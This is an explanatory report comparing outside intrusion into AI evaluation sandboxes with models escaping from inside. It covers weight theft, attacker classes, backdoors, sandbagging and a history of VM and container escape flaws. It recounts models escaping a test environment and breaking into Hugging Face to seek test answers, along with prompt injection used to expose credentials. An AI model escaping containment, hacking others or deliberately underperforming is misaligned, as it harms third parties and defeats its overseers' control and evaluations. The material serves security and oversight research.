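# Breaking into the sandbox of a dangerous AI model: intrusion from outside compared with escape from inside

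## What does it mean to breach a model's sandbox from outside?

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the code running inside it can reach. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run software they do not trust. Organisations that test artificial intelligence use them too, above all for models that act as agents, where the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result and decides on the next step. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, runs such commands in a sandbox so that it can measure what a model can do without exposing sensitive systems, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Some of these tests, usually called dangerous-capability evaluations, look for the ability to do serious harm, for example by breaking into computers.

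The isolation can fail in two directions. In an *outbound escape*, the model, or code that it runs, gets past the limits of its sandbox from inside. In an *inbound compromise*, a person, a program or another AI system gains unauthorised access to the model's environment from outside. Most public discussion concerns escape, and researchers have built tests for it, such as SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI introduced in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*. Intrusion from outside is the older problem in computer security, but it has had less attention for AI models.

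### The machines around a model

Everything in a sandbox ultimately runs on a physical machine. That machine and its system software form the *host*. The core of its operating system is the *kernel*, which hands out memory, files and devices to every program. Code that takes over the kernel therefore controls everything that depends on it, as the glossary in METR's *Isolation Levels* points out. (METR is a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.)

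A *container* is a lightweight sandbox that shares the host's kernel. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, written for the US standards agency NIST, that each application gets its own view of the operating system, in which it can see and affect only itself, while one kernel serves them all. A *virtual machine* (VM) is a software-made computer with its own operating system, and so its own kernel. The *hypervisor* is the program that runs VMs on the host and keeps them apart. Chandramouli (2018) explains in *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms* that the hypervisor does for whole operating systems what an ordinary operating system does for applications.

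A kernel flaw exposes more in a container than in a virtual machine (VM). A container shares the host's kernel, so an attacker who exploits that kernel from the container reaches the host. A VM has its own kernel, so exploiting the same flaw there gives the attacker control of only the VM, and they would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. For this reason Docker runs coding agents in small VMs, according to its *Isolation layers*. METR also offers gVisor, a program that imitates a kernel and answers the sandbox's requests in place of the real one. Designers can also combine these methods. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) runs its escape tests in a container inside a VM, so that a model that breaks out of the container still cannot reach the machine running the test.

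The accounts, consoles and services used to create, start and repair all of this make up the *management layer*. Chandramouli describes administrators using it to create VM images, start and stop machines, move them between hosts, take snapshots and change the hypervisor's own settings. Containers have an equivalent, in which a registry stores images, the packaged files from which containers start, and a program called an orchestrator fetches the images and decides which host will run them. The management layer is important for intrusion because an administrator, or anyone who has taken over the administrator's account, can use these legitimate powers to copy a running VM or replace an image without exploiting any flaw.

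### Where the model itself is

The phrase "sandboxed model" suggests a model inside a box, and early theorists pictured it that way. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, defined a container for artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an extension of the software on which the AGI runs. The container had to block unintended channels of communication, protect log files from the AGI and support checks that could shut it down. It also had to make runs repeatable, return the hardware to a clean state after each test and stop parallel tests from signalling to one another. These requirements address threats from the AGI itself, although an outsider who altered the logs would ruin a test just as thoroughly.

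Tests today usually run the model outside the sandbox. A trained model consists of its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its answers, and anyone with a copy can run it. One set of servers holds the weights and computes the answers. The model's commands run in the sandbox, a separate environment that normally contains no copy of the model. A control program connects the two. AISI uses Inspect, its open-source evaluation software, which runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in at the model's request.

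METR treats the same division as a trust boundary. Its control program, the "runner", makes every call to the model. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, the sandbox has neither a key to the model nor the address of the gateway that handles the calls.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's engineers first put the control loop, the log and the place where its Claude models ran code into one container. Credentials were therefore in the same container as unvetted code, and an attacker only had to use a hostile instruction to persuade Claude to read its own environment. The engineers then separated the model and its control loop (the "brain") from the sandbox (the "hands"), kept the log apart from both, and put credentials where code in the sandbox cannot reach them.

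An intruder who got into a sandbox built this way would find the test files, the agent's work so far and some computing power, but the weights and the key to the model would be elsewhere. The sandbox's own network connection would not be the most promising way in, since METR's agent sandboxes accept almost no incoming connections. However, the runner can reach into every container through the management interface, because it has to set up the test and score it, and the sandbox's network rules do not apply to that path. Control of the runner, or of the accounts behind it, is therefore more useful to an outsider than a weakness in the sandbox.

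### The two directions side by side

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes the security risks of agents to users, the model's own misbehaviour and external attackers. The attackers may target the software in which the agent runs, the software that coordinates it or the proxy that carries its traffic. Outbound escape is a form of model misbehaviour. "Outside" means outside the sandbox, so inbound compromise covers both external attackers and insiders who exceed their permissions.

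| | Outbound escape | Inbound compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The model under test, or code that it runs | An outside attacker, an insider without permission, or another AI system |
| Where they start | Inside the sandbox, with whatever access the test gives | Outside it, sometimes with a stolen or misused account |
| Which boundary they cross | The container, VM or network limits around the model's commands | The logins, management layer, suppliers or network limits that protect the environment |
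| What they want | Often something that helps with the task, such as internet access or the answers | Use of the model, its weights, test results or computing power |

The same event can be an escape for one organization and an intrusion for another. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026 its models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for the solutions to their test.

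Prompt injection is harder to classify. An outsider plants instructions in a file or web page, and the agent carries them out from inside the sandbox. Anthropic groups it with external attacks, which fits the outsider's intent. But the outsider gains influence over the agent, and whether they also gain access to the environment depends on what the agent can reach.

A designer's choice of adversary also shapes what a sandbox protects. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, assumes that the agent itself is hostile. Its threat model covers attacks from the sandbox on the host, but not attacks from a compromised host on the sandbox. It also covers attacks in both directions between the sandbox and other machines, so even a design that starts from a hostile agent has to allow for attacks arriving over the network.

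### An imaginary evaluation

Suppose a laboratory wants to test how well a new model finds software flaws. A *weights server* holds the model and computes its answers. A *tool sandbox*, a container inside a VM, runs the model's commands. A *package service* keeps copies of common software so the sandbox can install what it needs without using the open internet. Transcripts and scores go to a *log store*. A contractor who wrote some of the test questions has an *account* for starting runs and reading results.

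The contractor logs in and starts a run. The control program sends the first question to the weights server, receives a command in return, and passes it to the tool sandbox. The sandbox fetches a library from the package service, runs the command and returns the output. The control program forwards the output to the weights server and records the exchange in the log store. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times.

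| Part | Outbound escape | Inbound compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights server | At risk only if an escaped agent moves on through the internal network | A target for theft of the weights, or for unauthorised use of the model |
| Tool sandbox | The starting point | A possible target, but with no weights and no model key inside |
| Package service | A possible way out, because the sandbox has to communicate with it | A possible way in, because it takes in software from elsewhere |
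| Log store | At risk if the agent can alter records or find answers there | A target for anyone who wants unpublished results |
| Contractor account | At risk only if its credentials lie within the agent's reach | A direct way in that may require no technical flaw |

Real set-ups resemble this one. Before the July incident, OpenAI gave each run its own container, controlled the network boundary separately and supplied software through internal copies of the public package collections. Intrusion and escape most clearly share the package service, because it exists to connect an isolated environment with material from outside.

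The two columns differ most for the contractor account. On METR's platform, a person's groups determine which models they may use and which results they may read, according to METR's *Security*. If those groups were broad, a thief with a stolen account could query the model and read the logs without entering the tool sandbox. Narrow groups limit that access.

The parts need not belong to one organisation, either. An outside evaluator usually reaches a developer's model over the internet with a key, so the weights server is at one company and the sandbox and logs are at another. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company ran some of its cybersecurity tests in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside firm. An intruder can try to get in through any of the five layers of evaluation infrastructure listed in AISI's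 *Engineering Playbook*: isolation, the test software, the connection to model providers, the platform on which researchers work and the large-scale computing that hosts models.

### Why developers test without the usual safeguards

The developer of a public AI product trains the model to refuse some requests, monitors its use, and adds classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. Many dangerous-capability evaluations leave out some of these protections on purpose. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity test without the production classifiers to estimate the models' maximal ability. If a classifier stops the model halfway, the developer can't tell from the low score whether the model could have finished. The developer needs to know that to decide how strong the public product's safeguards have to be.

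Testing "without safeguards" can mean several things. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the classifiers and monitoring of the public product, but they kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. OpenAI's models were less likely than usual to refuse cybersecurity requests. The kind of model an intruder would reach therefore depends on the evaluation, and a helpful-only model would resist harmful instructions the least.

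Anthropic says that running a model without its release safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is "appropriately contained". It was writing about models that got out, but the condition has to cover intrusion as well, because a model that cannot leave its sandbox can still do harm if a stranger can send it instructions and read the answers. Reflecting this risk, METR (2026) puts keys to models without production safeguards in the second-highest of its four classes of sensitivity, together with keys to unreleased models. Only information such as a developer's architectures, training processes and release dates ranks higher.

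### Limits of the public record

Few companies have published accounts of outsiders trying to get at their evaluation systems. METR published one in August 2026, describing two events that it regards as near-misses. In March, attackers got into a cloud machine outside METR's own infrastructure, where a researcher was running agents. They stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR withdrew the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and added spending alerts where it could. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems, making heavy use of AI agents. A tip-off had suggested that they wanted money and perhaps access to the most advanced models. METR found no sign that they obtained private data, and it now runs its public applications separately from its internal systems.

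Neither event breached an evaluation sandbox that held a dangerous model's work. The March thieves gained *access to a model*, so they could send it requests and read its replies. A *breach of the sandbox* would have given them the environment where a model's commands run, and *theft of the weights* would have given them the model itself, which they could run without its developer. Any of these can happen without the others, though "breach" may refer to any of them. The distinction matters for any account of outside access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too potentially damaging to release in April 2026.

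A lack of public reports is weak evidence that nothing happened. Anthropic learned of its three incidents only in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two affected organisations that it had reached by then had not noticed. OpenAI disclosed only in August what its agents had done in May and June. Both companies could reconstruct events partly because they had records of what their own models did. A human intruder leaves no such transcript, only traces scattered across login records, network logs and suppliers' systems, so the public record probably undercounts intrusions by more than it undercounts escapes.

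## Who would break in, and what would they gain?

The thieves who took METR's key in March 2026 spent its credits on models that anyone could have paid to use. An intelligence service would want something harder to get and could work for years to get it. To compare such different attackers, the US nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) divided hostile operations into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to the people, time and money behind them. Each class can do whatever the weaker classes can.

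| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyists, or better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals, or capable groups on a low-priority job |
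| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, existing access | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | About 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
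| OC5 | About 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The classes describe operations, so one group can appear in several. A capable group's low-effort operation counts as OC2, but the same group could mount an OC3 operation against a target it cares about. Insiders fit the scale awkwardly. A disgruntled employee has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access. RAND put both in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment.

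### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND then listed 38 *attack vectors*, methods that could bring a thief closer to a model's weights. It included a method if someone had demonstrably used it on a real system, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched that it had been used in secret.

| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting unrepaired flaws, including "zero-days", which the software's maker does not yet know about |
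| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords, using exposed keys |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in login and encryption systems |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Configuration errors, less protected copies of the data |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, imitating a model from its answers |
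| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reading a machine's physical emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment, code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a recruit |

The list covers only theft of the weights. It omits poisoned training data and most prompt injection, which would interest an intruder who wanted to corrupt a model.

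For each attack vector and class of operation, RAND published a feasibility score from 1 (low) to 5 (high), an estimate of how likely a single operation of that class would be to succeed using that vector. The scores draw on interviews with 32 experts: 14 from frontier AI companies, six from governments, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI companies, and two insider-threat specialists. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and each score is a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. The researchers disregarded estimates that known attacks contradicted.

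The scores are for attacks on an imagined average technology company with basic protections, so a high score does not mean that the attack would work against a leading AI laboratory. An attack also counts as a success if it brings the thief one step closer to the weights, even if several steps remain.

The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes of attacker. They differed more over physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and the abilities of states, so the scores are least certain for the attackers with the most resources. RAND judged eight of the 38 vectors probably infeasible for attackers below OC4. It also suspected it had underestimated the threat, because national-security experts said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, though readers cannot check this.

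Weak attackers have options too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework from weights to research know-how, and experts scored its 44 attack vectors in the same way. They rated several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed credentials, exploiting misconfigured systems, deceiving staff and compromising software packages. These methods depend mostly on defenders' mistakes, and a tester can expose a password no matter how strong the sandbox is.

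### What an intruder could gain

A copy of the weights is the most valuable thing to steal, because it spares the thief almost the whole cost of making the model. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, cited estimates that training GPT-4 had cost $78 million, while running a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief who runs the model independently escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on chosen examples.

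The developer cannot undo the theft of its weights. Its best chance of noticing comes while the thief is copying them, since a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and RAND expects that size to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Afterward, the developer cannot see how the copy is used. An agent that escapes a tool sandbox usually leaves its weights behind, so it still depends on the developer's servers for every step, and the developer can stop it. OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An escape would cause as great a loss as theft only if the model also copied its own weights out.

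An intruder with a working key can use a model without having a copy of it. The developer can notice the misuse in its logs and bills, although the thieves in the METR case had three weeks. It can then cancel the key, but the intruder keeps any answers already received. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the helpful-only versions used inside companies substantially increase the potential for misuse. An escaped agent has the same abilities, but it usually pursues some version of its assigned task, whereas a thief can direct the model at any target.

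A rival can also use large numbers of a model's answers to help train its own, a technique called distillation. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US government agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The requests went through commercial interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, so the campaigns are evidence of demand for these models but provide little evidence about the security of test environments.

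A model that looks for software flaws also produces a list of them, and that list may itself be worth stealing. Delaney and colleagues recount that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off the general market because it could find and exploit zero-days on its own. Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that capable attackers can break into the channels researchers use to report zero-days and so receive a steady supply. Attackers could also get zero-days from the stored logs of a cybersecurity evaluation.

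A list of software flaws is much smaller than the model's weights, so watching for large transfers would not catch the theft of the list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the same difficulty with research know-how, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The loss is partly reversible, because each flaw loses value once the software's maker repairs it and users install the repair. But the developer must know about the theft to hurry the repairs, and the only sign may be a record that somebody opened a file. If an escaped agent gave its findings away instead, the developer could use the transcript of the run to decide which flaws to report first.

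*Tampering* leaves the model in place but makes it, or the evidence about it, unreliable. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect developers to notice crude damage to the weights because the model would perform much worse than saved versions. But a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger, can stay dormant throughout testing. An attacker could also replace the whole model with a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend guarding against this with checksums, short codes computed from the weights that change if the weights change.

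They rate states as the most likely attackers, with insiders and terrorists moderately likely. They leave out financially motivated criminals, who would earn more by stealing the weights or by ordinary cybercrime. Insider sabotage has been reported before. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden triggers, repeats a Chinese news account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing its code.

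Falsifying test results may be the simplest kind of tampering. Someone who could edit the log store might make a dangerous model look harmless, and the developer might then release it with weak safeguards. If the developer notices before the release, it can restore a clean copy and rerun the tests, but it cannot undo a release that has already happened. A model can also corrupt its results without escaping, by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Protected logs would not reveal this, because the performance they record would itself be misleading.

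Finally, an intruder could *release* the model to everyone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes an adversary who strips out the safeguards and redistributes the unrestricted version at scale. A release is usually easy to notice, but by then it is too late to reverse. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which hinders casual users, but determined users can keep or repost their own, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Release also removes the barrier that RAND's classes describe. If a state steals a model and keeps it secret, only that state can misuse it, but once somebody publishes the model, amateurs who could not have stolen it can download it.

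The harm from a leak depends partly on what is already public. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a leak might make an ability widely available some months early. Those months matter if defenders need them to fix software. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that he worried most about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible, which remains possible after better models appear.

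Few actual losses are on record. RAND knew of one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be right if theft does not include leaks by people who were allowed to have the model.

### Why a leak weakens a capability test

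Theft can also invalidate conclusions that a developer has already drawn from its tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain the reasoning in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. If testers try and fail to make a model help with, say, a cyberattack, the developer infers that the model does not add to the danger of misuse. This inference holds only if the testers are better than real attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, since an attacker who tried harder might succeed.

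More effort can greatly raise an attacker's success rate. In one benchmark of software attacks, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of a common type. With better tools from a later project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

Testers can allow for this by giving themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training or permission to fine-tune the model for dangerous skills. If the testers still fail, an attacker with the ordinary public product will probably fail too. But once the weights leak, the attacker can do the same fine-tuning, with no deadline and no limit on attempts. The test result may still be accurate, but it no longer supports the claim that outsiders can do less than the testers. A stolen key to a helpful-only model weakens that claim less, because it gives the thief only one of the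 testers' advantages, and only until the developer cancels the key.

This argument requires the weights to stay secret, but secrecy may not be enough. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match states, which have large resources and secret expertise, even when nothing has leaked. They also note that states may have little use for a model that does not exceed human abilities, since they could pursue their goals directly. That second point is weaker for cybersecurity in 2026 than it was in 2024, because models now find flaws on their own. The advantage is therefore most useful against amateurs and ordinary criminals, and a public release of the weights would remove it against them too.

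### Is intrusion the greater danger?

Nevo and RAND's researchers make the strongest case that outsiders deserve more attention, although they study theft of weights and don't compare intrusion with escape. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that theft by a state would risk catastrophic misuse and undermine work on keeping AI systems under control. A human attacker already has a harmful purpose, which a model may never form.

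An intruder can also choose when to act. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A spy already in the company's network could have waited for the model to arrive. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

Nevo's arithmetic about employees supports the same conclusion. If a company is 98% sure of each of the 50 people who can read the weights, and their choices are independent, the probability that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. That leaves almost a two-in-three chance of a theft. The calculation shows how quickly small doubts add up and why companies should let few people read the weights. It is not a forecast, because the 2% is an assumption rather than a measured rate and has no time period attached.

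The defences may also be weaker than one would expect of such important companies. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reported in December 2026 that security assessments had placed both companies below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders.

The first reason to rank the model above outside intruders as a threat is that it is inside the environment in every run, so it needs no stolen password and gets thousands of chances. Delaney and colleagues choose misbehaving AI and insiders as the two main threats from internal models, and set outside hackers aside unless they work with an insider. They reason that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, but this doesn't account for how much more an internal model might be worth. Their report describes internal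 models as more capable, sometimes without safeguards, and increasingly attractive to thieves.

It is now hard to object that AI models lack the ability to break in. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, that benchmarks and expert assessments had already led the group to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. The speed of these attacks is also a worry. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company matched the attacker's pace by using AI to analyse its logs in hours instead of the usual days. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out, so a test that is adequate against human misuse could still miss the danger from the model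 itself.

Human intruders and escaping models differ less in speed and intent than they seem to. The attackers who probed METR in May 2026 made heavy use of AI agents, so human intruders can also work at machine speed. OpenAI's models broke into another company while looking for test solutions, so a model does not need a malicious goal to do what a malicious intruder would.

It is more useful to compare how often intrusions and escapes happen and how much harm they do. Escapes and similar incidents are better documented, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed some. Nobody can work out how often intrusions succeed, because the number of attempts is unknown, so the record does not show that intrusion is more common than escape.

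The claim is stronger for the harm done by a single success. An intruder who copies the weights causes a permanent loss, while the documented escapes left the developer in control of the model, even where they harmed others. That difference depends on keeping agents away from the weights. Delaney and colleagues expect models that automate AI research to need extensive access to company code, training systems and computing power, and an agent with that access could also cause a permanent loss.

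## What does the history of virtual machine and container escapes show?

Published escapes from virtual machines go back to at least 2009, and most exploited bugs in software that imitates hardware. A VM needs a screen, a disk and a network card, so the hypervisor or a helper program supplies software versions of them. The guest, the operating system inside the VM, constantly sends data to these virtual devices. If their code mishandles the data, the guest may be able to write to the host's memory.

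### Virtual devices and shared processors

In April 2009, VMware, a leading maker of virtualisation software, fixed an early flaw of this kind. The flaw was in the virtual display of several VMware products and could allow a guest to run code on the host. Kostya Kortchinsky of the security company Immunity used it in an escape named Cloudburst, which he demonstrated at that year's Black Hat conference.

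In May 2015 Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a memory overflow in the virtual floppy disk controller of QEMU, an open-source program that imitates hardware. The hypervisors Xen and KVM also relied on QEMU's device code. The flaw dated from 2004, but CrowdStrike knew of no attacks that had used it. The affected projects published patches when the news came out. Disabling the virtual floppy drive did not always help, because an unrelated bug could leave the faulty code running.

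Leaving a device out of the build altogether is safer. When QEMU had another memory flaw in 2026, in a debugging device, Red Hat's customers were unaffected because Red Hat builds QEMU without that device, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-3842*.

The processor leaks that researchers began disclosing in January 2018 let an attacker read memory that should be out of reach, but did not give the attacker control of the host. Meltdown and Spectre, which Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero and several academic groups found independently, exploited the way processors work ahead of the program they are running. This leaves traces from which an attacker can infer what the memory contains.

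Foreshadow, which followed in August 2018, mattered more for virtual machines. Academic teams found the original flaw in Intel processors, and Intel then found a variant that let a guest read data from the hypervisor or from another VM using the same processor core. The fixes combined new processor microcode with changes to operating systems and hypervisors, and some operators also stopped different customers from sharing a core. When these leaks were disclosed, the public evidence came from laboratory demonstrations, and no attacks had been confirmed.

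### Containers and the GPU toolkit

Container escapes more often come from the program that sets up the container than from a virtual device. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) count 16 published flaws in runc, the most common such program, and classify 13 as escapes.

One of these became public in January 2024, when a researcher at the security company Snyk reported that runc could leave a container with an open reference to the host's files. In November 2025 runc's developers disclosed three more escapes on a single day and released repaired versions at the same time. All three escapes involved the special system files that runc attaches to a container as it starts, and at least three older flaws were of the same type. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not examine whether anyone had used the flaws in real attacks.

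Machines that run AI models often also use the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors (GPUs). In September 2024 NVIDIA patched a timing flaw, found by the security company Wiz, that let a container started from a malicious image reach the host's files. The patch was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued another in February 2025. In July 2025 NVIDIA fixed a separate escape flaw that Wiz had found in the toolkit. Neither company reported attacks through these flaws.

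Researchers also exploited flaws in the toolkit at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in 2025 (SecurityWeek, 2025) and again in 2026 (Windows Report, *Researchers Exploit Microsoft Edge And Windows 11 At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). The contest rules require the attack to start from a crafted container image. An outsider could therefore use such a flaw by persuading someone to run a crafted image, or by running one on GPU machines shared with other customers.

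### An escape in criminal hands

The clearest case of attackers using a VM escape concerns ESXi, VMware's server hypervisor. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, patched three flaws that Microsoft's threat intelligence centre had reported. Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) describes an attack that has to cross two boundaries. An administrator inside a guest could exploit a timing flaw to run code in the host process that serves that VM. This process is itself sandboxed, but a flaw in the ESXi kernel could let an attacker escape. The third flaw leaked the process's memory to the guest. Broadcom had information that attackers had already used all three flaws, and it offered no temporary workaround.

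Broadcom did not describe the attacks, but the security company Huntress later described an intrusion from December 2025, which SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* (2026) recounts. The attackers came from outside, and escaping from a VM was a middle step in the intrusion. They entered through a compromised remote-access device, took over a Windows administrator's account, and brought in a toolkit that escaped from a VM and installed a backdoor on the hypervisor. They were probably preparing to deploy ransomware.

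Dates inside the toolkit suggest that somebody built it by February 2024, a year before Broadcom's patch. Huntress had only moderate confidence that the toolkit used these three flaws, according to Help Net Security's *CISA confirms exploitation of VMware ESXi flaw by ransomware attackers*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since confirmed that ransomware attackers have used one of them, the kernel flaw. Patching was also slow. In January 2026, SecurityWeek cited a count of more than 30,000 internet-reachable ESXi servers that might still be vulnerable.

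Hacking contests show what skilled people can do to current software, but not how often criminals do it. In May 2025, Nguyen Hoang Thach of the Singapore company STAR Labs achieved the first ESXi escape in Pwn2Own's history, according to STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*. He exploited a flaw in the virtual network adapter, according to the copy of Broadcom's advisory held by the vulnerability database GCVE. A second contestant also broke ESXi that week.

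In May 2026 Thach again broke ESXi through the virtual network adapter, as Broadcom (2026) confirmed. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that another team's attempt did not succeed within the time allowed. VMware (2026) dates the fix to 29 July, 74 days after the demonstration. The repeat shows how hard it is to remove every bug from a complicated virtual device, even after a public break.

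### What 2026 added

Many clouds and AI sandboxes run on KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel. In 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed *Januscape*, a flaw that had been in KVM for 16 years and allows virtual machine escapes. It is a use-after-free, meaning that a program keeps using memory it has already released. SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems* describes it as the first known KVM exploit that works on both Intel and AMD processors. Google paid Kim $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).

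Linux developers merged the fix on 19 June. By 8 July, demonstration code was public but no attacks were known, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026). In August, Kim disclosed another escape, *Zapscape*, in the same part of KVM, the code that translates memory addresses for guests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the demonstrated attack runs commands on the host with full privileges, and that a fix is available.

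The risk from both flaws is greatest on hosts that run untrusted guests and allow *nested virtualisation*, which lets guests run VMs of their own. AI sandboxes add to the demand for this feature, because a company that puts each agent in a small VM on ordinary rented cloud servers is running VMs inside a VM.

Small hypervisors built for running untrusted code, of which AWS's Firecracker is the best known, had a good record until 2026. In April 2026 AWS disclosed that a memory error in a virtual connection between guest and devices could let a guest with administrator rights crash Firecracker's process or possibly run code on the host. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), running code on the host would need additional conditions, the faulty feature is off by default, and no AWS service was affected. AWS thanked Anthropic for reporting the error.

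The same spring, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a guest-to-host flaw in a hypervisor. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* calls the affected software "a production virtual machine monitor", which is another term for a hypervisor. Several products fit that description, so the two findings may be unrelated.

Cloud Hypervisor, another small hypervisor, had its first published escape-class flaw in May 2026. It was also a use-after-free, in the virtual disk. A second flaw in Firecracker could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count the two Firecracker flaws as its first in the escape class, although their list includes an older memory overflow that they mark as a potential escape. They know of no published attack that uses either of the 2026 memory errors to take over a host from start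 to finish.

### How five AI sandboxes compare

In May 2026 Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products for running AI-generated code, all installed on one physical server with default settings. Three use small VMs, gVisor imitates a kernel, and Daytona runs ordinary containers.

| Product and engine | Risky features reachable (of 14) | Host details exposed (of 28 checks) | Engine flaws published in two years (escape class) | Engine version in the default installation |
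|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for over 471 days |
| e2b (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted; not public for the hosted service |
| microsandbox (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | 0 | Updated every one to three months |
| gVisor | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Follows current releases |
| Daytona (runc) | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |

The "risky features" are 14 operating system functions that earlier attacks on kernels and containers have used. The counts aren't comparable across kinds of sandbox, because programs in a container reach these functions in the host's kernel, while programs in a VM reach them only in the VM's own kernel. One reason arrakis ranks worst is that programs in its guest can use nested virtualisation, which Januscape and Zapscape depend on.

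As another barrier, some engines filter the requests that their own process can make to the host kernel. Firecracker's filter permits 55 kinds of request and gVisor's permits 84. The testers found no filter on the processes of microsandbox or Daytona. Daytona also starts its containers in a "privileged" mode, which turns off several of Docker's protections. An operator cannot restore them without changing Daytona's code.

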